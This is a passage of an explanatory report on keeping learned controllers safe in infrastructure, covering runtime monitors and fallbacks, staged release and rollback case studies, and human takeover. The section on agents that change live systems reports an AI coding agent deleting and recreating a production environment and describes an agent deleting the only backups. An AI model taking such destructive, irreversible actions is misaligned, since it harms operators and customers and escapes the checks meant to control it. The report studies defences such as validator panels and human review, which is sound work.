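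They left out the prediction step because the computer had little time to spare and their estimate of the region was cautious. They acknowledge that a bad enough command could, in principle, take the pendulum beyond recovery within one cycle. To check the estimate, they simulated the fallback from points along the edge of the region while varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and the pendulum recovered every time.

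The same team built a rover that drove itself along a corridor. Its monitor used distance zones instead of an ellipsoid. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 m/s and then at 1 m/s, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person cleared it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack, and the rover still finished the course. These tests show that the parts work together, but there were too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

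Jäger and colleagues used two fallbacks to give the main controller more freedom. Their robot, designed to deliver parcels along pavements, must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. One fallback drives at 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of positions, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually returns to the path sooner. The monitor accepts a command if either fallback could recover from the result, and it can switch to the faster one during a recovery.

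The team first used a simulation that matched their mathematical model. In each of 4,000 runs, they made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. Having both fallbacks available brought a modest gain for the added complexity, as the monitor let the robot drift 0.44 metres on average before switching, compared with 0.41 for the slower fallback alone and 0.39 for the faster one.

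Later, on a real urban test track, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. Apart from activations at the start and finish, the fallbacks took over three times in three runs, never for much longer than a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. In the team's other tests on the real robot, the monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, within a 50-millisecond cycle. A safety guarantee depends on the worst case, and the researchers have not explained why it was almost 150 times the average.

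### Data-centre cooling at Google

The best-known learned controller to operate with limits and a fallback ran the cooling at several Google data centres. It began in 2016 as an advisory tool, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Operators found that carrying out its recommendations by hand took too much effort, so Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let the software change the settings itself.

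Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discarded low-confidence actions and chose the most efficient remaining actions that met the operators' safety limits. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

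If the AI controlling Google's cooling broke a limit, the system moved automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary on-site rules at any time. Google made these transfers gradual to avoid a sudden change in cooling. It also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, deliberately giving up some savings.

Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level when autonomous control began and around 30% better nine months later. These figures compare the plants with their own past rather than with similar plants under the old rules, so other changes may have contributed. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the limits blocked an action or the fallback took over, and they describe no proof that the fallback could always recover. Such a proof is probably less important for cooling than for a train, since a controller that acts every five minutes must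 be controlling a fairly slow process.

Google planned to widen the limits and use the technology in other industries. In 2022 DeepMind and Google described trials with Trane, a maker of building equipment, at two other sites. The trials reduced energy use by about 9% and 13%. Documented examples in public infrastructure are still rare.

### When the monitor has the same faulty sensors

A monitor that receives a wrong measurement can allow a dangerous command. Suppose the train's speed sensor reads 1 m/s too low. At a true speed of 20 m/s, the monitor uses 19 m/s in its calculation and acts 200 metres before the signal instead of 220, so the train stops about 20 metres past the signal. If the main controller uses the same sensor, it has the same wrong reading.

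Nesti and colleagues' rover had this weakness. Its monitor used only lidar, a laser range-finder, because lidar measures distance more reliably than a camera. But the neural network also steered by lidar and used the camera only to recognise the end of the course. A lidar fault could therefore have sent the rover towards a wall and prevented the monitor from detecting the wall.

One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, as safety instrumented systems in chemical plants do. Another is to assume the largest error the sensor could plausibly have. If the sensor can read up to 1 m/s low, the monitor can add 1 m/s to every reading, and the train above would then stop in time. When the sensor is accurate, the monitor acts only slightly earlier, at about 242 metres instead of 220. This protects only against errors of the assumed size, so the monitor would still fail if the sensor were stuck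 at zero.

Components can also flag their own data as unreliable. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component output "unknown" or a degraded status, rather than a guess, when its inputs fall outside the conditions it was built for. Crenshaw applied a similar idea in a laboratory where model cars sometimes collided. An improved camera system located the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and reported its confidence in each location, so other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

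### When the physical model is wrong

The recoverable region is only as accurate as the engineers' description of the machine. If wet leaves on the rails halve the train's braking to 0.5 m/s², a monitor that acts at 220 metres is far too late. The train passes the red signal at about 14.5 m/s, even though the sensors, monitor and fallback all work as designed.

Jäger and colleagues measured this problem. In their matching simulation, the monitor needed to predict only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. They then repeated the tests with different prediction lengths in a more realistic simulator, which included wheel slip and noisy sensors, and on the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from the planned path, which should have stayed below 1 metre.

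| Prediction | Realistic simulation, gentle circle | Real robot, three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With the shortest prediction, a method that had kept the robot safe in 4,000 simulated runs let the real robot stray by more than 11 metres. With a half-second prediction, the only violations on the real robot came from the version with two fallbacks, when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery.

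Looking 0.75 seconds ahead fixed the problem in all the tests, but the researchers found that figure by trial and error, so the original proof no longer covers the real robot. The robot completed 70 interventions at this setting without a violation. By the zero-failure bound, this supports a claim that at most about one in 23 interventions would lead to a violation. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that the proof would cover the safety margin again.

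A railway could do the same with its brakes. If it assumed a braking rate of 0.5 m/s² all year, the monitor would act at about 430 metres, even on dry rails. If the railway could measure how slippery the rails are, it could use 430 metres when they are slippery and 220 when they are dry, but the monitor would then depend on that measurement.

### When control keeps changing hands

A monitor that returns control to the AI as soon as the system re-enters the recoverable region may have to take it back a moment later. Each switch can jolt the equipment, and alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if it is stable under either one alone.

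The usual fix is to require a larger safety margin for returning control to the main controller than for letting it keep control. In the pendulum, the gap between 1 and 0.1 served this purpose. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is inside a smaller core region around its path. During a recovery, they allow switches only to a faster fallback, so a system with two fallbacks can switch between them at most once. They also tried three margins within the core region and found no systematic effect.

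A wide gap means more time on the fallback. With the 0.75-second prediction, the faster fallback controlled the robot for an average of 2 seconds per intervention on the gentlest circle but 12.7 seconds on the tightest. This hardly matters for a delivery robot, but a water utility might find its expensive learned controller off for much of every stormy week.

Frequent switching between the AI controller and the fallback is also a sign that something is wrong, perhaps a drifting sensor or a model operating outside its training conditions. A sensible rule would be to keep the system on the fallback after, say, three switches in an hour, until an engineer has found the cause.

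### When the recoverable region is too small

If the region covers only a small part of normal operation, the fallback will be in control most of the time and the learned controller will bring little benefit. The region may be small because the fallback is weak or because the calculation is too conservative.

A stronger fallback makes the region larger. If the train's brakes could slow it at 2 m/s², its monitor could switch at 115 metres instead of 220. Engineers can also calculate separate regions for different conditions. The delivery robot can recover from different positions on left and right bends, so a single region for all bends could include only the positions from which it can recover on every bend. Jäger and colleagues' monitor estimates the bend ahead and uses the larger region for that bend. This works only if the estimate is right, and in one test a sudden change in the planned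 path triggered a needless switch.

Large systems are harder to certify. The robot's safety calculation involved only two variables, its distance from the path and its heading, yet certifying one fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop. If engineers divide the range of each variable into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 combinations, four give 100 million, and ten give 10²⁰. A regional power grid has thousands of relevant variables. Jäger and colleagues' method reduces the number of combinations by dividing ranges only where necessary, but not by enough to check a whole grid this way.

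The practical answer is to guard small parts of the system, such as one tank or the voltage at one substation. But protective actions that are each safe locally can still add up to a problem for the grid, as happened with the data centres in Virginia.

The region can also shrink if demand outgrows what the fallback can supply, so a utility should recalculate it whenever demand changes, not just when the software changes.

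### When no simple check exists

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. If a complicated program sorts a million numbers, a few lines of code can confirm that the result is in order and no number is missing. A train's stopping distance is also easy to check. But no short program can confirm that a neural network was right to report an empty road, because it would have to recognise anything that might be there.

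*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for self-driving cars that uses lidar only to detect whether something is there, which is easier than identifying it. Geometry guarantees that the monitor will detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the sensor and the software. Lower obstacles have to be closer before the guarantee applies, which limits how fast the car can safely drive.

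In simulation, the researchers made the driving network fail to detect a stationary obstacle in its lane. Without the monitor, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs; with it, the car stopped in time every time. When they moved the obstacle to a neighbouring lane, the network alone drove past it safely in all ten runs, but the basic monitor stopped the car in nine of them. An improved monitor used the network's estimate of the lane lines to work out which obstacles mattered, and the car finished seven of the ten runs.

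That improvement makes the monitor partly dependent on the component it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the guarantee as long as lane detection works and is independent of obstacle detection. In their test, both outputs came from the same neural network, so this independence is doubtful. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface could make both outputs wrong at once, and their analysis shows that the improved monitor can then be riskier than the basic one. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

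Other errors are hard to catch because the system stays within its physical limits. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73%. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the rate rose from 28% to 75%.

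In tests without faults, the better monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had taken over but could not prevent the failure, since it could only slow down and follow the lane. More accurate detection would not have helped much in most of those runs. Preventing those failures would have required a more capable fallback, which would be harder to verify.

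A water controller could make the same kind of mistake by keeping every tank within its limits today while using up the water the town needs tomorrow. If demand is forecast to exceed supply by 100 cubic metres an hour for 20 hours, the reservoir must hold at least 2,000 cubic metres beforehand. A monitor can check this with one multiplication and a comparison, but only if the forecast is accurate and an engineer has thought to write the rule.

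## Staged release and rollback

A monitor and a fallback limit the harm a bad controller can do, but engineers have to update the monitor, fallback and controller, and any update can introduce a new fault. Staged release means putting a change into service on a small part of a system first and widening it only if no fault appears. Rollback means returning the system to an earlier version of its software, model or settings. Both cost little compared with the failures they prevent. Staged release works only if the fault appears while few units run the new version, and rollback works only if operators can still restore the earlier version when they need it.

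### From replay to full service

Suppose a water company has 10,000 pump controllers like the one in the tank example and wants to replace their hand-written rules with a learned model.

A staged release would begin with offline replay, in which the company feeds last year's recorded measurements to the model and compares its commands with the old controller's. Replay covers a year, including storms, in an afternoon, but the recorded measurements don't change in response to the model's commands. If the model would have started the pump at 3.2 metres, the recorded level still falls to 3 metres because the old controller waited. From then on, the model receives readings that its own commands would never have produced. Replay can therefore expose a wild command, but the company needs a simulator to detect the slow harm from many slightly odd ones.

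Next, the model runs alongside the live system without controlling it, which engineers call shadow mode. It receives live measurements, but its commands go only to a log. This reveals problems that tests on clean recordings miss, such as late messages or a site computer too slow for the model. However, somebody has to read the log. If 100 sites each make one decision a minute and the model disagrees with the old rules on 2% of them, the log gains 2,880 disagreements a day. Staff could check the largest ones and a random sample of the rest. They should also check that the shadow model doesn't slow the live controller, since both may run on the same processor.

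The model then takes control of a small first group, say 100 pumps, and its commands affect the water for the first time. The company wants sites where a failure would do little harm, but those are often the easiest to run. A sensible compromise is to start with low-risk sites, then add a few difficult ones, with old valves or steep pressure changes, before expanding further.

If the first group runs well, the company widens the release to 1,000 pumps and then to all of them. Each stage has criteria that automatically stop the release, such as any overflow, too many pump starts in an hour, or too much time on the fallback controller. The company should write these criteria down beforehand and have software enforce them, because people who have worked on a project for a year can explain away almost any bad reading.

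Rollback needs testing too. Before widening the release, engineers can put the old version back on some of the first group and confirm that the pumps still run.

### The chance of catching a fault

If a fault strikes each unit with probability p per day, and the units fail independently, the chance that at least one of n units fails within d days is

1 − (1 − p)^(nd)

The table gives this chance for a p of 0.001.

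| Units in the first group | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

A first day without failures in a 100-pump trial is weak evidence of safety. A fault that would cause ten failures a day across 10,000 pumps has a 90% chance of causing none in the trial's first 24 hours. Running 100 pumps for a week and then 1,000 for another week raises the chance of seeing at least one failure to 99.95%.

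The formula also assumes that staff can recognise the new fault, which is harder if pumps already break down for other reasons. If ordinary breakdowns affect each unit with probability 0.002 per day, 100 units would have an average of 1.4 breakdowns in a week without the new fault and 2.1 with it. A rule that stops the release at four breakdowns would stop a good version 5% of the time and a faulty one only 16%. With 1,000 units, a rule with the same rate of false alarms would stop about half of the faulty releases. Criteria that count something rare and specific, such as overflows, work much better than a count of everything that goes wrong.

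The formula doesn't apply to a fault that is triggered in every unit at once, for example by a date, an expired certificate, the first hard frost or a message from a central server. Suppose the trigger occurs on one day in 1,000 and stops every unit that runs the new version. Each unit still fails on one day in 1,000, so p is the same as before. But the chance of seeing the fault in a one-week trial is now 1 − 0.999⁷, or 0.7%, whether the first group has 100 units or 5,000. If the trigger comes after full release, all 10,000 pumps stop on the same day. Testers can improve the chance of finding the fault beforehand by running a longer trial or by producing the trigger on purpose, for example by setting a test controller's clock forward.

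Some faults appear only when neighbouring sites run the same version. For example, three pumping stations on a shared main might together overcorrect its pressure, though each would work properly if it were the only one updated. A first group scattered across the country would miss this fault, so the company should include at least one complete local network in the trial.

### Knight Capital, 2012

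Removing new code made an accident worse at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router made large numbers of unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

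The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had added code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open that morning. To mark orders for the programme, Knight reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. The company had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

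Knight released the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The staged release gave no useful warning, presumably because customers had no reason to send flagged orders, which triggered the fault, until the programme opened.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

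Staff searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, a natural reaction when trouble starts on the day of a release. But flagged orders were still arriving, and the flag triggered Power Peg in the old code on those servers, so all eight servers could now malfunction in the same way.

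The old code had been harmless the day before only because nobody was sending it that flag. Rollback restores a program but not the messages other systems send to it, so a rollback plan has to cover everything that changed with the release. Knight's losses averaged more than $10 million a minute, so the safer response was to disconnect the router first and diagnose it afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

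The company also had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would probably have exposed the problem within seconds. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

A water company needs a safe state ready for a failed rollback as well as for a failed release, because it can't disconnect its pumps as freely as a stockbroker can disconnect a router. Disconnecting the router costs money but puts nobody in danger.

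### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a file of patterns for recognising new kinds of attack, and computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, only 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected about 8.5 million computers, including some at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

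The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did little for the rest, which kept crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's software loads early in the Windows start-up process, so an affected computer usually crashed again before it could download a correction. Somebody had to start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online ten days later.

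The underlying mistake was a small mismatch in the number of input values. The file required the software to examine 21, but the software supplied only 20. In CrowdStrike's tests and in four earlier releases, the 21st position had contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software had never read a value there. The file also passed a separate checking tool, which was written for 21 values.

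CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it treated these pattern files as data rather than code and released them quickly, without stages, to keep up with attackers. Computers belonging to customers who had stayed a version behind could therefore crash too.

Releasing the file to even a few dozen computers first would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because p was close to 1. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files to successive groups of computers, waiting after each step and rolling back if problems appear. It also gave customers more control over when and where the files arrive, and listed rollback testing among its improvements.

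The distinction between code and data matters even more for learned components, because a trained model is mostly a large file of numbers. A utility with strict rules for new software might still let a vendor replace those numbers overnight, even though doing so can change a controller's behaviour more than an edit to its code.

The crash also shows why rollback shouldn't depend on the component that has just changed. A pump controller could keep the previous version of its software in a separate part of its memory and load it automatically if the new version fails to start twice in a row. The utility could then recover most sites without a network connection or a visit from a technician.

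### The Airbus rollback, 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, reviews the case from a safety engineer's point of view. Airbus suspected L104, a recent version of the software in a computer that controls the aircraft's pitch and roll. A particle from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and L104 was apparently more vulnerable to this than its predecessor, L103+.

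On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to go back to the earlier version. The European regulator required this before an aircraft's next flight, except for short trips without passengers to reach a workshop. The change potentially affected around 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed it, Airbus (2025) reported.

The rapid fix required a lot of work and disrupted some airlines. The Standard's *Global airlines race to fix Airbus jets US reports little disruption* gives two to three hours of work per aircraft, which comes to about 15,000 hours for the fleet, and some older aircraft also needed new hardware. The Japanese airline ANA cancelled 95 flights in one day, affecting 13,500 travellers. Avianca, a Colombian airline, had to fix more than 70% of its fleet and temporarily stopped selling tickets, according to Gulf Today's *Airbus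 A320 recall disrupts Asian travel as carriers scramble to patch software* (2025).

By rolling back, airlines removed one danger but also lost whatever L104 had added. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. Daniels assumes that Airbus will restore the new functions in a later version that tolerates flipped bits better.

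Airlines could roll back from L104 before anyone knew the cause. The US investigation was still open in May 2026, and Daniels can only guess that the cause was a new function in L104 that the other channels did not cross-check. Airlines could go back to L103+ without waiting because regulators had already approved it, it still fitted most of the aircraft, it could be installed while the aircraft were safely on the ground, and no schedule depended on L104.

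EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updates the original European order, requires airlines to amend the flight manual as well as change the software. It also lets them use other unaffected software versions, so they don't have to stay on L103+ permanently.

### What makes a learned component harder to revert

L103+ did the same job after the November 2025 rollback as it had before Airbus replaced it, but a learned model may behave differently after a rollback even if its parameters have not changed.

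Suppose a water company trains a model when a town draws 150 cubic metres an hour, then retrains it after a new housing estate raises demand to 180. Months later the new model malfunctions, so the company goes back to the old one, which schedules overnight pumping for 150. Over eight hours, the town draws 240 cubic metres more than the schedule allows for. In a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres, this lowers the water by 2.4 metres, enough to take the level from 3 metres to 0.6.

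Rolling back to the old model therefore partly means releasing an untested component, because nobody has tried it under current conditions. Retraining the old design on recent data would fix the mismatch, but it would produce a new version that needs its own tests.

People and other software also adapt to the new model. If its forecasts run 5% low, operators may learn to add 5%, and they will probably keep doing so for a while after the old model returns. An alarm system tuned to the new model's output may go off constantly after the rollback or miss real trouble. A second model trained on that output is harder to readjust than an operator, because nobody can simply remove a correction it has learned. The company may have to roll back both models together and then check what depends on the second.

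A rollback can cause an abrupt failure if the old model misreads data that the new one stored. Suppose the new model saves water levels in centimetres and the old one uses metres. After the rollback, the old model reads a saved level of 350 as 350 metres and stops the pump. Models that keep a memory of recent conditions have a related problem, because the numbers in one model's memory may be meaningless in another. Starting with an empty memory avoids this, but the model may then perform badly for its first few hours.

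Finally, the old version may no longer be available, because a vendor that runs the model on its own computers can retire it. Keeping a local copy helps only if the utility also keeps the exact settings, the code that prepares the inputs and the software libraries the model needs. By the time the utility rolls back, an old library may have a known security flaw.

Most of this is avoidable with some planning. The company can leave the old model running in shadow mode for a few months after the switch. Its daily output shows how well the old model would cope with current conditions, and any missing data feed becomes obvious before an emergency. During that period, the new model can save its data in both formats. The purchase contract can also require the vendor to keep the previous version running until the customer has approved a replacement.

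The old model will still become less useful with time, so the company should decide in advance when to stop using it as the rollback target. After that date, it is probably safer to switch to the simple fallback controller. Engineers also need to check that controller's settings against current demand, but they can do this by reading its rules.

### Agents that change live systems

An AI agent with access to a live system can make changes outside any release schedule. In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This account comes from the Financial Times, as summarised in Reuters' *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

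Amazon rejected the newspaper's interpretation and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

The newspaper's sources also described a second incident involving a different Amazon AI tool. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Decoder. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

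Amazon's account of the December interruption and the press account could both be true, because Amazon explains why the agent was able to act and the press describes what it chose to do. As Amazon argues, a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but a person might have hesitated first. Operators can fix permissions more easily than an agent's choices. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems, similar to the second-technician check that Knight Capital lacked.

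Bad advice from an AI tool can also lead to an outage. In March 2026, after reports about failures on its retail website, Amazon said that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents, and that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

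Some changes cannot be rolled back. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs disk space and deletes a folder called "active", taking the name to mean backups in progress. Ordinary access checks allow the command because it is valid and the agent has permission to run it. But the folder holds the only copies from which staff could restore the database, so once it is deleted they cannot roll back.

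He and Yu propose checking such a change before it runs. The agent submits its proposal with a record of the measurements it read and the tools it used. A panel of AI validators then votes on it. The validators can read data but not change anything. They use different underlying models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some roles have a veto. A separate program carries out the change only after verifying the votes.

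In tests on simulated infrastructure changes, a single validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel of validators approved 0.3%. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds, which is fast enough for deleting a folder but too slow for a circuit breaker. The approval rates exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a second opinion would be most valuable, so real changes would probably be harder to judge.

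As with any backup channel, the panel helps less if its members make the same mistakes. He and Yu therefore treat validators built on the same model as highly correlated unless there is evidence otherwise.

One argument against relying on human review is that it slows everything down, and that people who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly. This is a good reason to send people fewer requests, but not to remove them from irreversible decisions. An operator could let an agent restart a program freely, require a panel's approval for a new firewall rule, and ask a person before any permanent deletion.

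Operators can also make more actions reversible. Instead of deleting a folder immediately, an agent could move it to a holding area for 30 days. This needs spare disk space, so it would not fully solve the problem in He and Yu's example, but it would leave time to notice the mistake. Operators can also apply agents' changes in stages, starting with one site or region. Whether or not Amazon's account is correct, an interruption to one service in one region was a far smaller problem than the same deletion would have been in all 39 regions.

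### Slow release and urgent patches

Staged release can be dangerous when it delays the fix for a security flaw, because once attackers know about the flaw, every day of the trial leaves most of the system exposed. CrowdStrike released its pattern files without stages for much the same reason.

AI has sharpened this conflict in 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes companies racing to patch flaws that AI tools have found before hackers can use them, a rush that can itself cause glitches. It lists problems in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the FAA and the National Security Agency that appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. According to the report, Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, and the FAA's trouble began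 with a router installation.

The US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers caused them. The report makes a plausible general case that faster patching leads to more faults, but it doesn't show that a flaw found by AI led to any particular outage. There was also a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system that month, a reminder that leaving systems exposed is risky too.

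A rough calculation shows how the right delay depends on the threat. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, and a faulty patch released everywhere does 100 units of harm, the same as a successful attack. A one-hour trial on a small first group catches half of the faulty patches, and a seven-day trial catches 90%. The harm within the first group is negligible.

| Release plan | Expected harm if the chance of attack is 1% a day | Expected harm if it is 0.01% a day |
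|---|---|---|
| Everywhere at once | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One-hour trial | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| Seven-day trial | 7.0 | 0.27 |

The week-long trial is clearly best when an attack is unlikely. When the threat is high, it does more harm than having no trial, but the one-hour trial is still better than immediate release. The first hour is so useful because the worst faults, such as a crash on loading, often appear within minutes. An urgent patch therefore justifies shortening the stages but not skipping them.

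If attackers can find the same flaws, AI increases the daily chance of attack, which gives operators a reason to shorten trials. AI also increases the number of patches. If a new patch arrives every three days and each trial takes seven, two or three patches are always in trial. If a pump stops, engineers may not know which patch to remove, and removing one may break another that relies on it. Bundling the patches into a weekly release makes faults easier to trace but leaves some flaws open for longer.

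The New York Times' *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026) predicts that AI will cause more outages and disruptions. Goldstein's opinion piece, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026), points to how company boards judge return on investment. Test sites and rehearsed rollbacks are hard to justify by that measure because they produce no visible benefit in a year without outages.

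Unlike many office computers, a pump controller needs few outside connections, so a utility can close the route an attacker would use and then test the patch properly. It might disconnect the vendor's remote-access link for a week and send technicians to the sites instead. This lowers the daily chance of attack without shortening the trial. It doesn't work if the controller depends on that link, for example because it uses a learned component hosted by the vendor.

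An operator can set an emergency procedure in advance for flaws that need urgent fixes, specifying who may declare an emergency, which sites get the fix first, and how short the trial may be. An hour's trial can be worth the delay even during an attack, because a faulty update can spread widely in about that time. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes.

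## Returning control to human operators

Fallback controllers and rollbacks handle the failures that engineers planned for. When neither works, an operator has to take over. That operator may have spent years watching the automation but very little time running the process without it, and may have only a few minutes to find out what is wrong.

### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make its operators more important while making their job harder. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators, who mostly watch the automation and take over when it fails.

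Operators need practice to take over control well. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy correction a minute earlier caused an odd reading. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation because something has usually already gone wrong.

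An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is also hard, because even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

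The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get at handling failures. Suppose the water utility's pump controller fails once a year and five operators take turns on duty, so each handles a failure about once in five years. If a new controller fails only once in ten years, each operator would handle one every 50 years on average, which is longer than a career. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. This need can go unnoticed while the plant still has staff who ran it by hand before it was automated, but their successors will not have the same skills.

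*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument, based on a handful of studies, about hand-written control programs. It points out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person can't check whether each decision is correct, only whether it seems acceptable. This applies even more strongly to learned components, because they have no written rules that an engineer can compare with the decision afterwards.

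Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole field of designing for human users. It argues that the field treats variation in how people work as a liability, although few of its usual solutions would work without that variation.

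### From noticing to acting

To take over, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, all within the process safety time. The treatment-plant tank overflows after 100 seconds, and the sensor and valve take up 45 of those, which leaves the operator 55. If ten alarms go off together and the operator spends six seconds reading each one, reading them takes 60 seconds, which is too long to prevent the overflow.

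Some of the most detailed timings come from accident investigations. The table draws on *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency; *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, its US counterpart; and *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC.

| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Grid operators began to suspect that their alarm software had stopped (2003 blackout) | More than 90 minutes |
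| Understanding | Pilots said that they had lost their speed readings (Air France 447) | About 10 seconds after the autopilot disconnected |
| Understanding | The same pilots did not recognise a stall | 3 minutes 37 seconds from the main stall warning to impact |
| Acting | A captain began to trim against an unwanted nose-down command (Ethiopian Airlines 302) | About 12 seconds after the command began |

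Recorders and logs make these times fairly precise, but each comes from a single event that ended badly. They show how slow a takeover can be. Measuring how long one usually takes would require a controlled experiment with ordinary crews.

### Ninety minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working at about 14:14. The grid was still within its limits, and none of the company's high-voltage lines failed until 15:05, when one touched a tree, according to BTW Media. Staff therefore had about 51 minutes to discover that the alarms weren't working before they needed them.

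They did not discover the problem then, and no alarm sounded when the line failed. IT World Canada reports that the main alarm server had failed at 14:41 and its backup 13 minutes later. It dates the start of the software trouble to 14:40, later than the official account does. At 15:42, flickering lights in the control centre finally alerted the staff. More lines failed, and the blackout eventually cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to CBS News.

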